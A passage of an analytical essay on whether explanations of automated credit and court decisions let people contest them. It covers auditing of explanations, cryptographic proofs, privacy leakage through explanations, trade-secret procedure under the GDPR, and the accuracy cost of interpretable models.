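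Górski calls current practice a "regulatory fiction", in which lenders comply with the form of the law and consumers learn nothing useful. A proper justification would set out the facts of the case and the applicable law and contract terms, connect them in an argument, and explain why the lender considers each category of data relevant. A bank that relies on a scoring system should meet a standard similar to that of a Polish court, which may rely on an expert but can't justify its judgment merely by noting that the expert reached that conclusion.

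Wehnert (2023), in *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier used the term for language models in legal work, with the aim of gathering evidence for and against a model's output. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, make the related argument that descriptions of how a system works need justifications alongside them.

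In a refusal letter, "Your oldest account is 14 months old" is an explanation. A justification would add that, in the bank's records, borrowers with accounts younger than two years default twice as often as others. An applicant who has just moved from another country can answer the justification by showing twenty years of good credit abroad. The explanation alone gives her nothing to argue with, and Regulation B requires even less information than that.

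But a justification that doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision is dangerous, because it can hide the real grounds for a refusal. Górski's comparison with judges is therefore less reassuring than it seems. An appeal to a higher court can succeed if the stated reasons don't support the judgment. But if a bank's reviewer rejects the stated reason and then runs the same model again, it will produce the same refusal. A justification protects the applicant only if it defends the factors the model actually used, so it must be based on a faithful explanation of the model's decision.

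Engelfriet (2025) is more pessimistic in *An Uninterpretable Right*. Engelfriet argues that legal explanations presuppose someone who can trace the causes of a decision and defend it by a norm, while most machine learning models supply only statistical inference. Counterfactuals don't solve this problem, because "With a longer history, you would have got the loan" doesn't establish that the bank was entitled to demand a longer history. Engelfriet proposes a four-part test, the "legitimacy bridge", which links transparency to justification, and concludes that explanations can help auditors but can't serve as the legal foundation of accountability.

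*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman-Rozen and colleagues, 2024) goes further and urges regulators to reconsider the right to explanation itself. It describes explainable AI as an insufficient and even risky protection for human rights, because automated decisions differ so much from human ones. Part of the difficulty is that giving reasons in law is supposed to influence the person who decides. A judge who has to write down reasons may notice that they are poor and change the verdict. Computing Shapley values after a model has produced its score can't change the score.

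A duty to explain decisions can still affect the lender. A bank that knows it must name its reasons may drop an embarrassing input before it trains the model, which is close to what Congress hoped for when it created the American notice duty. In the column *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) calls the right to an explanation one of the most important remedies for people who want to contest AI, since understanding the system is arguably the first step. Explanations also matter when they reveal no error, because telling people why a decision went against them treats them as capable of judging and answering the reasons.

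The critics argue convincingly that explaining the model is not enough for a person to challenge a decision. Their arguments are much weaker as reasons to abolish the right to an explanation, because an applicant who knows less about a refusal will find it harder to dispute the facts or the justification.

### What recipients understand, and whether they appeal

All of this assumes that people can use the explanations they receive. The evidence on whether people understand them is discouraging, though much of it comes from people other than loan applicants. Górski reports that lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP. The tools marked the passages of a text that mattered most to a classification, while lawyers are used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. Tax lawyers in another study found such explanations completely unlike anything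 in their normal work. Some explanations needed instructions before readers could use them.

A lender also can't find the best letter by asking people which one they like. In six experiments for a Trinity College Dublin thesis, *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, participants chose between competing causes. They preferred causes that offered some control, such as a disease that medication can treat, but they chose a simple explanation that offered no control over a complex one that offered some. If applicants have similar tastes, they will prefer a letter with one reason to a letter with four, even when the longer letter contains the error they need to find.

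Researchers have more often measured whether reasons make automated decisions seem fair. In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach presented 4,250 people with three scenarios of public decision-making. Giving reasons made decisions seem fairer whether a person or a machine had made them. Machine decisions seemed less fair than human ones, but sufficiently individual reasons removed most of the difference. In two experiments on court rulings, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also found that greater interpretability narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

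In a more recent study of appeals, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The results, given as averages on seven-point scales, appeared in ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

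| What participants read | Intention to appeal (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How the AI reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

The researchers present this as a way to strengthen trust and perceived legitimacy, but it is a benefit only if the decisions are right. Discouraging hopeless appeals saves everyone time, but an explanation may also discourage justified appeals and leave wrong decisions in place. Average intentions to appeal can't separate the two effects. The experiment would need a group whose imagined ruling contained a discoverable mistake, to test whether the explanation helped them find it or discouraged them from looking.

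The two explanations lowered the intention to appeal by similar amounts, 0.93 points for the account of the recommendation and 0.80 for the account of how the AI works in general. This is concerning because the general account contains nothing specific to the participant's case, so it offers little help in judging whether the ruling was correct. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. People apparently responded to the courtesy of an explanation at least as much as to its content, and a decision maker can be courteous without revealing anything that would help a challenge.

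These participants were also only imagining a loss. People who have lost a home or a benefit may read an explanation more carefully, or give up sooner. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found no study of the effects on individuals there whose cases were triaged, advised on or decided with the help of AI. To establish whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers would have to follow real cases and count how many wrong decisions people got reversed.

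## Checking explanations of secret models, and what explanations leak

In the experiment on appeals, explanations made people less inclined to challenge a ruling, and a false explanation might do this as well as a true one. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court that had to enforce CK's right to information thought this right would be "meaningless and useless" if recipients could not check what they received, because any controller could then give false information.

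CK had reason to be suspicious because Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed a good score that did not fit her refusal. But most false explanations would not contradict anything the recipient knows. If a bank tells a woman that it refused her application because of her two late payments, she cannot find out whether the model used them.

### Pooling letters to check them

People who receive explanations of a model's decisions could pool and check them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many explanations a group of users or an outside auditor would need. Their auditor receives the data of randomly chosen people, with the model's decision and the explanation given to each person, but cannot run test cases on the model.

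Each explanation consists of a region R around the person and a simple rule g that should match the model f inside that region. An Anchors rule has this form. If the rule is "applicants with two or more late payments and less than two years in their job are refused", the region contains everyone who meets both conditions. The explanation's local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

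L(x) = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R )

The auditor sets a tolerance γ, say 10%, and tries to estimate how many people received an explanation whose local loss is at least that high.

An applicant cannot estimate how often the rule is wrong from her own case alone, because the rule fits that case by design. She needs records of other applicants the rule covers. Suppose the rule above covers 5% of applicants and a consumer group collects 1,000 records. The rule will cover about 50 of them, and if 10 of those 50 applicants got loans, it is wrong about 20% of the time. But if the rule covers only one applicant in a million, the 1,000 records almost certainly include nobody else it covers, so they could not show whether the bank invented the rule.

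An auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many small regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this does not work in general. Let λ be the share of people in the smallest region and ε the error the auditor will accept. For every auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of records is no more than

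n = c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this number grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region nearly doubles the records required. They also describe an auditing method whose needs grow at the rate 1/λ, so the size of the regions really is the main obstacle. The constant in the proof is small, which makes the theorem a better guide to growth than to exact numbers. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a later work on learning theory, supports the negative result.

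The regions can become very small when a model has many features. In a constructed example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Around any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either fails for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is one person in 81 with five features and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

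Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. This is too strong for short rules about loans, because real credit data do not lie on spheres, and they accept that an auditor can check Anchors rules on tables with few features. But it understates the problem with a typical American notice. They note that Shapley values don't fit their framework because they come with no region and no rule. Similarly, a notice that gives "delinquency and inquiries" as its reasons implies nothing about any other applicant, so other applicants' decisions cannot refute it.

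A consumer group would also struggle to get a random sample, because successful applicants receive no adverse action notice. If the group collects only refusals, everyone in its sample will have been refused, whatever their region, so even a false rule will look perfect.

Even an explanation that passes the audit can be misleading. In the earlier example of the misleading surrogate, the rule "people who use more than 90% of their credit limit are refused" is right for 190 of the 200 people it covers, so its local loss is 5%. It would pass an audit with a tolerance of 10%, even though the model ignores credit use. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust, and they think progress requires an auditor with more access to the model.

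### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

An applicant can use cryptography to check part of an explanation while the model stays secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built *ExpProof*, a system in which the bank sends the applicant a zero-knowledge proof along with her LIME explanation. The proof convinces her that the bank computed the explanation correctly from a particular model, and it reveals nothing else about the model.

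Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's parameters. Nobody can work out the parameters from the string, and the bank cannot later find different parameters that match it. The bank must therefore use the same model for every applicant, and for both the decision and the explanation. It can either publish LIME's settings or commit to them in the same way. The system assumes that the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, is public.

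For each applicant, the bank then has to prove four calculations:

- **The random variants.** LIME scores altered copies of the applicant, and a bank could pick copies that suit it. The applicant's software therefore sends a random number, which the bank combines with one it committed to earlier, so that neither side controls the selection.
- **The model's outputs.** The bank proves that the committed model produced the output for each variant.
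- **The distance weights.** Proof software handles exponentials badly, so the proof compares each weight with a table of precomputed values.
- **The fitted coefficients.** Repeating the whole regression inside the proof would be slow. The bank shows instead that no other coefficients could do much better.

The last step uses a standard result from optimisation. If l(w) is the penalised error of the bank's coefficients w, and w* are the best possible coefficients, a related formula g(u, v) gives a value that l(w*) cannot fall below. Therefore

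l(w) − l(w*) ≤ l(w) − g(u, v)

The proof only has to show that the right-hand side is small.

Yadav and colleagues also tested a version called BorderLIME. If an applicant is far from the approval threshold, the model may refuse all the altered copies near her, so LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. BorderLIME searches in several random directions for a nearby profile with the opposite decision and explains the model there. The table's figures are averages for small neural networks, with 300 altered copies per explanation. The versions in the table omit the distance weights, and omitting them made little difference to how well the explanations matched the model.

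| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the bank to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time for the applicant to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

At that speed, one server could prove about 1,200 LIME explanations a day, which would be fast enough for many lenders. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units. With 20 features and one output, such a network has 625 parameters, about a twentieth of the 12,301 in the small credit network. The tree ensembles had five or six trees, rather than 500. Rounding the networks' numbers for the proof software also reduced accuracy by about 1%.

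Such a proof would expose a mismatch like the one in CK's case. It would also stop a bank from trying several settings after a refusal and keeping the most convenient explanation. The bank could still choose convenient settings in advance, because the proof covers only the calculation.

The proof does not make LIME's explanations any better, and in the FinRegLab tests LIME did little better than random choice on complex models. Yadav and colleagues warn that a developer can train a model to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. Detecting that would require a separate proof of how the developer trained the model. The proof also does not check the applicant's data, so an explanation based on somebody else's missed payment would pass.

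### What explanations reveal about the model

A lender might keep its model secret because competitors could copy it, applicants could game it, or it might reveal personal data it was trained on. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that gradient-based explanations can undermine this secrecy.

For a linear model, the gradient is the list of the model's weights, so one gradient explanation reveals the whole model. For a network with d features and one layer of h hidden units, the number of explanations an outsider needs to reconstruct the model provably grows roughly in line with h and does not depend on d. If the outsider sees only the model's outputs, the number needed grows with d times h.

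In experiments on image classifiers, explanations reduced the number of queries needed to make a good copy of a model by a factor of about 1,000 for the simplest model, 100 for small networks and 10 for large ones. For one small network that recognises handwritten digits, making a copy with 95% accuracy took 10 explanations, or 1,000 queries that returned only outputs.

Counterfactual explanations also leak information about the model, because each one usually lies close to the approval threshold and so shows roughly where part of that threshold runs. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) gives the first theoretical analysis of how a copied model's error depends on the number of counterfactuals the copier has obtained. This leakage matters in Europe because the CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might be enough of an explanation for CK.

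These results should worry a company that answers unlimited queries with full numerical explanations. They are much weaker evidence against refusal letters, because an applicant receives one letter with a few phrases and no numbers, and an outsider who wanted more would have to submit more applications. A bank that cites model copying as a reason to withhold even a short letter is overstating the evidence. Model copying is a better reason to withhold an online tool that lets people test altered inputs, though limiting the number of tests would reduce the risk.

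### What explanations reveal about people in the training data

An explanation sent to one person can also disclose something about another. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an outsider who already has someone's data could use an explanation to tell whether the model was trained on that data. Learning that someone's data was used to train a bank's model might reveal that the person once borrowed there, and with a model that detects benefit fraud, it might reveal a past investigation.

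Half of the records in the tests came from the training data, so guessing whether a record was in that data would be right 50% of the time. Gradient-based explanations leaked enough information to do significantly better than guessing. Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from, and these explanations indirectly show how close a record is to the boundary. Integrated Gradients leaked somewhat less.

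In experiments with synthetic data, there was no link between a model's explanations and whether a record was in its training data when there were few features. The link grew stronger as features were added, then weakened once there were so many that the model failed to learn. A scorecard with ten characteristics therefore probably reveals less about its training data than a network with hundreds of inputs.

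Explanations that cite influential training cases leak much more. Shokri and colleagues could recover almost the entire training set from them when the data had many features. People from minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model. A lender that explains a refusal by describing similar past borrowers should therefore not use real ones. The Vienna expert's proposal to give CK a list of other people's scores raised a related problem, and the Vienna court asked whether only an authority or court should see third parties' data.

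One defence is to use explanation methods that average over many altered inputs, such as SmoothGrad. Shokri and colleagues found that these methods resist this type of inference better. They attribute the protection to the use of unrealistic inputs, which can also make the explanation less faithful. In experiments by Milli and colleagues, the same averaging gave practically no protection against copying, so a lender cannot assume that a method that protects its customers' privacy also protects its model.

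Differential privacy, a stricter approach, adds enough random noise that no single person's record has much effect on what the lender releases. Milli and colleagues doubted whether it was a workable way to stop people from copying models through explanations. The noise could also make the reasons in refusal letters inaccurate. The four-factor applicant's Shapley values include 2.5 for inquiries and 2 for short history. If the lender added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each, short history would rank above inquiries in about 24% of letters. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and a lender could hardly defend a reason that ranked higher only because of random noise.

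### Weighing secrecy against the right to know

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK any more. Austrian law supported this argument, because it generally excluded access to personal data when access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR, because a supervisory authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A controller that considers information secret must give it to that authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit the person's access, but it should not result in a refusal to provide any information.

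This procedure avoids most of the leakage described above. Supervisory authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so the lender can show them much more than it could safely put in a letter. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which the Vienna court took as a guide, also lets courts limit access to documents and hearings to a small group in disputes about stolen secrets. That group must include at least one person from each side and the lawyers. The Vienna court asked about a stricter arrangement in which only the authority or court would see the material.

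It also asked whether that body could use the material to check independently that the explanation was true. The CJEU's answer covers the weighing of interests and the extent of access, but does not mention such a check. The judgment does not forbid one, and Article 58 of the GDPR entitles supervisory authorities to all the information they need for their tasks. But an authority could comply with the judgment by deciding how much CK may read, without checking whether the explanation is correct.

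Many authorities may also lack the skills to check explanations. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024), a review of the European debate, reports warnings that regulators may lack the expertise to examine complex systems, and that resources differ between member states. Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects disputes about when and how controllers should consult the authorities, and more work for those authorities.

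Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, provide some evidence on the access an examiner needs. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who answers a question about one input with the model's response to another. They used a separate network to detect the false answers. Its score is the probability that it ranks a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50.

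When the auditing network was given only the model's yes-or-no decisions, it scored about 0.50 however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. Of the model's three hidden layers, the one nearest the output added 0.06, the one nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle one added almost nothing. Access to internals mattered much less for another task, estimating the difference in average predictions between two groups, where more queries and a larger auditing network helped most.

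The models had only five inputs, and Goyal and colleagues note that other auditing methods might do better with the same access. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.7. An authority should therefore avoid relying on answers that the lender supplies. If it can run the model itself, it can enter the applicant's data and see the output. The table lists what it would need to fully check a refusal letter.

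| What the authority wants to find out | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether the lender used the right data | The applicant's record exactly as it entered the model |
| Whether the model produced the refusal | The version in use that day, the threshold and any further rules |
| Whether the lender computed the reasons correctly | The explanation software, its settings and the reference data |
| Whether the named factors affected the score | The ability to run the model on altered versions of the record |
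| Whether the developer trained the model to hide a reason | The training data and code, or a proof of training |

Only the last row requires the material that lenders probably guard most closely. For the other rows, an examiner could work on the lender's premises, or on a sealed copy, without taking any parameters away. The examiner would still need judgement to choose which altered records to test, because faithfulness measures can conflict.

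### When the lender does not have the model

All of this assumes that the lender can hand over the model, but many decision makers buy theirs from vendors. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes decisions produced by a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human actions, often controlled by different companies. The organisation that owes the explanation often lacks the evidence to give one. Its logs may record the inputs and outputs of the vendor's service, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing. If the vendor has since updated the model, reconstructing a contested decision may be impossible.

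The SCHUFA judgment closes part of this gap, because it puts the duty on an agency that sells decisive scores. But if a bank runs purchased software on its own applicants, the bank makes the decision and owes the explanation, even if it has never seen the parameters. The trade-secret procedure doesn't help, because the bank cannot give an authority information it never had. Article 58 also applies to processors, companies that handle personal data on the controller's behalf, so an authority can question a vendor that hosts the model. A vendor that only sells the software and never handles applicants' data is probably outside that power.

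A bank that can query the vendor's model can compute LIME or SHAP explanations itself, since neither method needs the model's parameters. The difficulty is the number of queries. The original LIME experiments used 15,000 variants for one explanation, 15 times as many queries as Milli and colleagues needed to copy their digit classifier from outputs alone. The comparison is rough because LIME's variants all lie close to one applicant, but a bank that explains thousands of refusals would collect outputs from much of the model's range. The vendor therefore has a commercial reason to limit the queries on which the explanations depend.

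The bank has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can insist that the vendor keep old versions of the model, record which version produced each score, supply explanations, and cooperate with authorities. With a system like ExpProof, the vendor could also attach a proof to each explanation without showing the bank the model's parameters. The bank would still have to keep its own record of the threshold and any rules it applied afterwards, because the vendor's proof would not cover them.

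## Using interpretable models instead, and what it costs in accuracy

A lender that uses an opaque model needs explanation software, stored model versions and perhaps cryptographic proofs before anyone can check a refusal letter against the model. An interpretable model removes most of this work, because the calculation that produced the score also supplies the reasons. But it may score more applicants wrongly.

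### How readable models supply reasons

A scorecard is a sparse linear model, which adds up a few weighted features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes RiskSLIM, a program that searches directly for whole-number points from −10 to 10 instead of rescaling a regression, and penalizes each feature that gets any points. One of its models uses five features to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. For example, a person gets one point for at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 on release, and loses one for being 40 or older. One point means a 50% risk and two points mean 73%. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests for theft can see that their two points come from their age and their arrests.

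A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the model tries in order. CORELS, another program that Rudin describes, finds the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. For data from Broward County, Florida, the program produced this list:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
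2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rule that applies is the explanation. Here the first three rules all lead to the same prediction, so meeting the conditions of any one of them guarantees that prediction and is a sufficient reason for it. If the rules led to different predictions, the explanation would also have to include the fact that no earlier rule applied. In a short decision tree, the explanation is the set of answers along the person's path. Anyone can also see that this rule list uses sex, which would be illegal in an American credit model.

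Additive models are more flexible. Their general form is

log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that converts one feature's value into a contribution. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) changer or not?*, note that the curves can capture arbitrary patterns and still remain readable. Risk might rise steeply with the first two late payments and then level off, for example.

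An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that learns its curves from very small decision trees. Training starts with flat curves, then fits a tree that uses only income to the model's current errors and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the income curve. It does the same for late payments and each of the other features, and cycles through them all thousands of times. Since each tree uses a single feature, the program can add up the trees for that feature and store the result as one curve. An ordinary tree ensemble doesn't allow this, because its trees mix features. Many EBMs also include a few terms of the form f(x₁, x₂) for pairs of features that interact.

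Suppose the bank used an additive model for the woman who wanted 8,000 euros. Each curve is centred so that its average contribution is zero. The constant is −2.9. Her income contributes −0.3, her debts 0.1, her late payments 0.9, her time in the job 0.4 and her oldest account −0.1. The sum is −1.9, which corresponds to a 13% risk of default. The bank can name late payments and time in the job as the main reasons without running LIME or SHAP.

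Monotonic constraints let the score move in only one direction as a feature rises. They rule out absurd reasons for a score, but they don't make a large network such as the Wells Fargo model readable. In an additive model, a lender can check such a constraint by looking at that feature's curve.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, at least on tables of meaningful features such as income and late payments, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Many researchers assume that a model has to be opaque to be highly accurate, and a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units.

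Rudin's credit example is a 2018 competition run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Entrants had to build an opaque model to predict default and then explain it, but interpretable models were just as accurate on the data. An additive model won one of the prizes.

Another example compares the CORELS list with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, yet the two had similar error rates in Broward County. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about opaque machine learning. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would apparently be readable if its owner published it. Rudin also observes that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict rearrest about equally well, which is more relevant.

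Simple models may also lose less accuracy in daily use. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each factor, and the errors are independent, about 73% of files with 130 factors will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of files with three factors. Developers can also find mistakes in the data more easily if they can read the model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

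Rudin argues that accurate, interpretable models should exist because data are finite, so many different models can come close to the best achievable accuracy. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, and it also makes predictive multiplicity possible. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains functions that a simpler model can approximate well, so it probably contains an interpretable model too. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect such models, not as a proof, and the argument doesn't include a method a lender could use to find one.

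### Why a restriction can raise or lower the error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the question without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some of the available models, H, as interpretable, which gives a smaller set H_I. If R*(H) is the lowest error that any model in H can achieve, then

R*(H_I) ≥ R*(H)

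Restricting the choice to interpretable models can only raise the lowest achievable error or leave it unchanged, because the full set of models includes the interpretable ones.

But training doesn't necessarily find the best model. Its actual error is

error of the trained model = R* + extra error from learning on limited data

A larger set gives the training algorithm more ways to fit chance patterns in the data, so the second term is often larger for complex models. Suppose the best possible tree ensemble would misjudge 20% of applicants and the best possible scorecard 22%. With 1,000 past loans, learning might add six percentage points to the ensemble's error and two to the scorecard's. The scorecard would then have the lower error, at 24% compared with 26%. With a million loans, both additions would be close to zero and the ensemble would be more accurate.

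This result is compatible with Rudin's view. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a study of such trade-offs, finds that accuracy and interpretability conflict only where no accurate model is interpretable. Whether such a model exists depends on the data and on how much accuracy a lender is prepared to give up, so only measurement can settle it.

Interpretability can also require more computing time. In an example from Dziugaite and colleagues, finding a short logical formula for the data is intractable, while finding a longer one is not. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that models optimised for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train. The extra time is often manageable, though. CORELS, for example, needed less than a minute for the Broward County data.

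### Measured gaps on tabular data

Most credit studies report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* reports that Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit data sets in 2015 and found that ensembles improved AUC by 0.03 to 0.05 over the standard approach. That result shaped the field for a decade, but it provides little evidence about current additive models.

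In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Accuracy therefore doesn't always require an opaque model, but an additive model may still be less accurate on a particular data set.

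*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods, including EBMs and TabPFNv2, on 51 data sets. TabPFNv2 is a pretrained tabular model. Such models are neural networks that have learned from a very large number of other tables, often artificial ones. Given a lender's past cases and a new applicant's data, they make a prediction without further training.

The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. After tuning, the tree ensemble LightGBM scored 1532, the EBM 1292 and a linear model 919. LightGBM's 240-point lead over the EBM means that it should win on about 80% of data sets. TabPFNv2 scored 1414, although this includes substitute results from a basic tree ensemble for the data sets it couldn't handle.

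Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much, and the margins look very different. The table includes CatBoost, another tree ensemble. All the figures are AUCs, except in the last row, which gives an average error.

| Data set | Linear model | EBM | CatBoost | TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default (GiveMeSomeCredit) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | Not run |
| Good or bad customers | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.744 | 0.743 |
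| Staff changing jobs | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.804 | Not run |
| Response to marketing | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.919 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section (lower is better) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

On the credit data, the linear model trails CatBoost by 0.026 and the EBM trails it by only 0.002, so replacing straight lines with curves closed more than nine-tenths of the gap. The EBM does not always come this close. In the last row, its error is 80% higher than TabPFNv2's, probably because the features interact strongly. The benchmark also averages several fitted EBMs, and the average is harder to read than the single EBM a lender would want to use.

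Pretrained models have improved since then. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model with 53 million parameters that outperforms tuned tree ensembles on TabArena in a single pass. The model is far more opaque than those ensembles because its output depends on both its parameters and the table of past cases supplied with each request.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 14 data sets about loan default. TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost and 0.715 for logistic regression. The gap of 0.035 between CatBoost and logistic regression falls within the range that Lessmann and colleagues found. But the comparison doesn't include an explainable boosting machine (EBM), and the logistic regression used plain numerical values where a scorecard would use bands. The gap therefore shows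 how much accuracy a very simple model loses, and a better interpretable model might lose much less.

Small samples reduced the gap, as the theory predicts. With 750 past loans, CatBoost scored 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. In another experiment, Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters from the data. When 15% of borrowers defaulted, CatBoost scored 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716, but when only 0.25% did, logistic regression led with 0.689 to CatBoost's 0.683. TabPFN-3 beat both, with 0.718, because it uses patterns it learned from other tables. Scarce data is therefore a weaker reason to use simple models than it was before pretrained models existed.

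AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. On average, logistic regression predicted a default rate within 0.1 percentage points of the actual one, while TabPFN-3 underestimated it on all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.4 points. A bank that refuses everyone above a 10% risk would have to correct TabPFN-3's estimates first, but standard methods exist for this.

Evidence from outside credit is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, where the best ensemble beat the main transparent model by less than 0.1 in AUC on average. The review calls this gap modest, but a gap close to 0.1 would be very large in credit scoring. Billa and colleagues tested seven interpretable classification methods on 79 data sets and found that their ranking varied across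 data sets. A lender therefore has to try several before concluding that interpretable models don't work on its data.

### What a gap means in loans and money

The number of people each model misclassifies can be calculated from the averages published by Baesens and colleagues. The table assumes that the lender refuses everyone the model flags as a likely defaulter.

| Model | AUC | Refused, per 1,000 applicants who would repay | Approved, per 1,000 applicants who would default |
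|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 367 | 352 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 305 | 345 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 291 | 325 |

Compared with CatBoost, logistic regression refuses 62 more of every 1,000 applicants who would repay and approves slightly more of those who would default. The average default rate in the data was about 22%, so among 1,000 applicants, logistic regression refuses about 48 more who would repay and approves one or two more who would default. If a repaid loan earns 400 euros and a default costs 4,000, using logistic regression costs the lender about 25,000 euros more per 1,000 applicants.

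These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers set each threshold to balance missed defaulters against false alarms, whereas a lender would base it on its own profits and losses. The 48 people still matter to the legal debate, because an exact explanation is little comfort to someone who would have got the loan from a more accurate model. An EBM might avoid most of this harm. If wrong refusals rose in proportion to the AUC gap, a gap of 0.002 would mean about four extra refusals per 1,000 good payers.

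### Images

Deep learning has a major advantage with photographs and scans, because no single pixel has a useful meaning. A scorecard of pixels would explain nothing, and the lender's other usual alternatives don't work on images either, so researchers have tried to make part of the network readable.

Rudin describes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, the network might score its head as similar to that of one sparrow in the training images and its throat as similar to that of another. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species, so the similarities are part of the model's actual calculation. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person may not see the resemblance.

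Concept bottleneck models use named concepts instead of prototypes. Suppose an authority assesses storm damage claims from photographs. One part of the model scores concepts such as missing tiles, cracked walls and standing water, and a simple second part calculates the decision from those scores alone. A claimant can object that the wall isn't cracked, and an official can correct that score and rerun the second part.

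This helps with a challenge, but it explains only half of the model, because a deep network still turns the pixels into concept scores. Developers also have to label many images with every concept, and a concept missing from their list can't properly affect the decision. If the scores are fractions such as 0.63, the model may also learn to encode unrelated information about the photograph in their exact values. For long texts, no readable model can yet replace a language model.

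### What a readable model leaves unsolved

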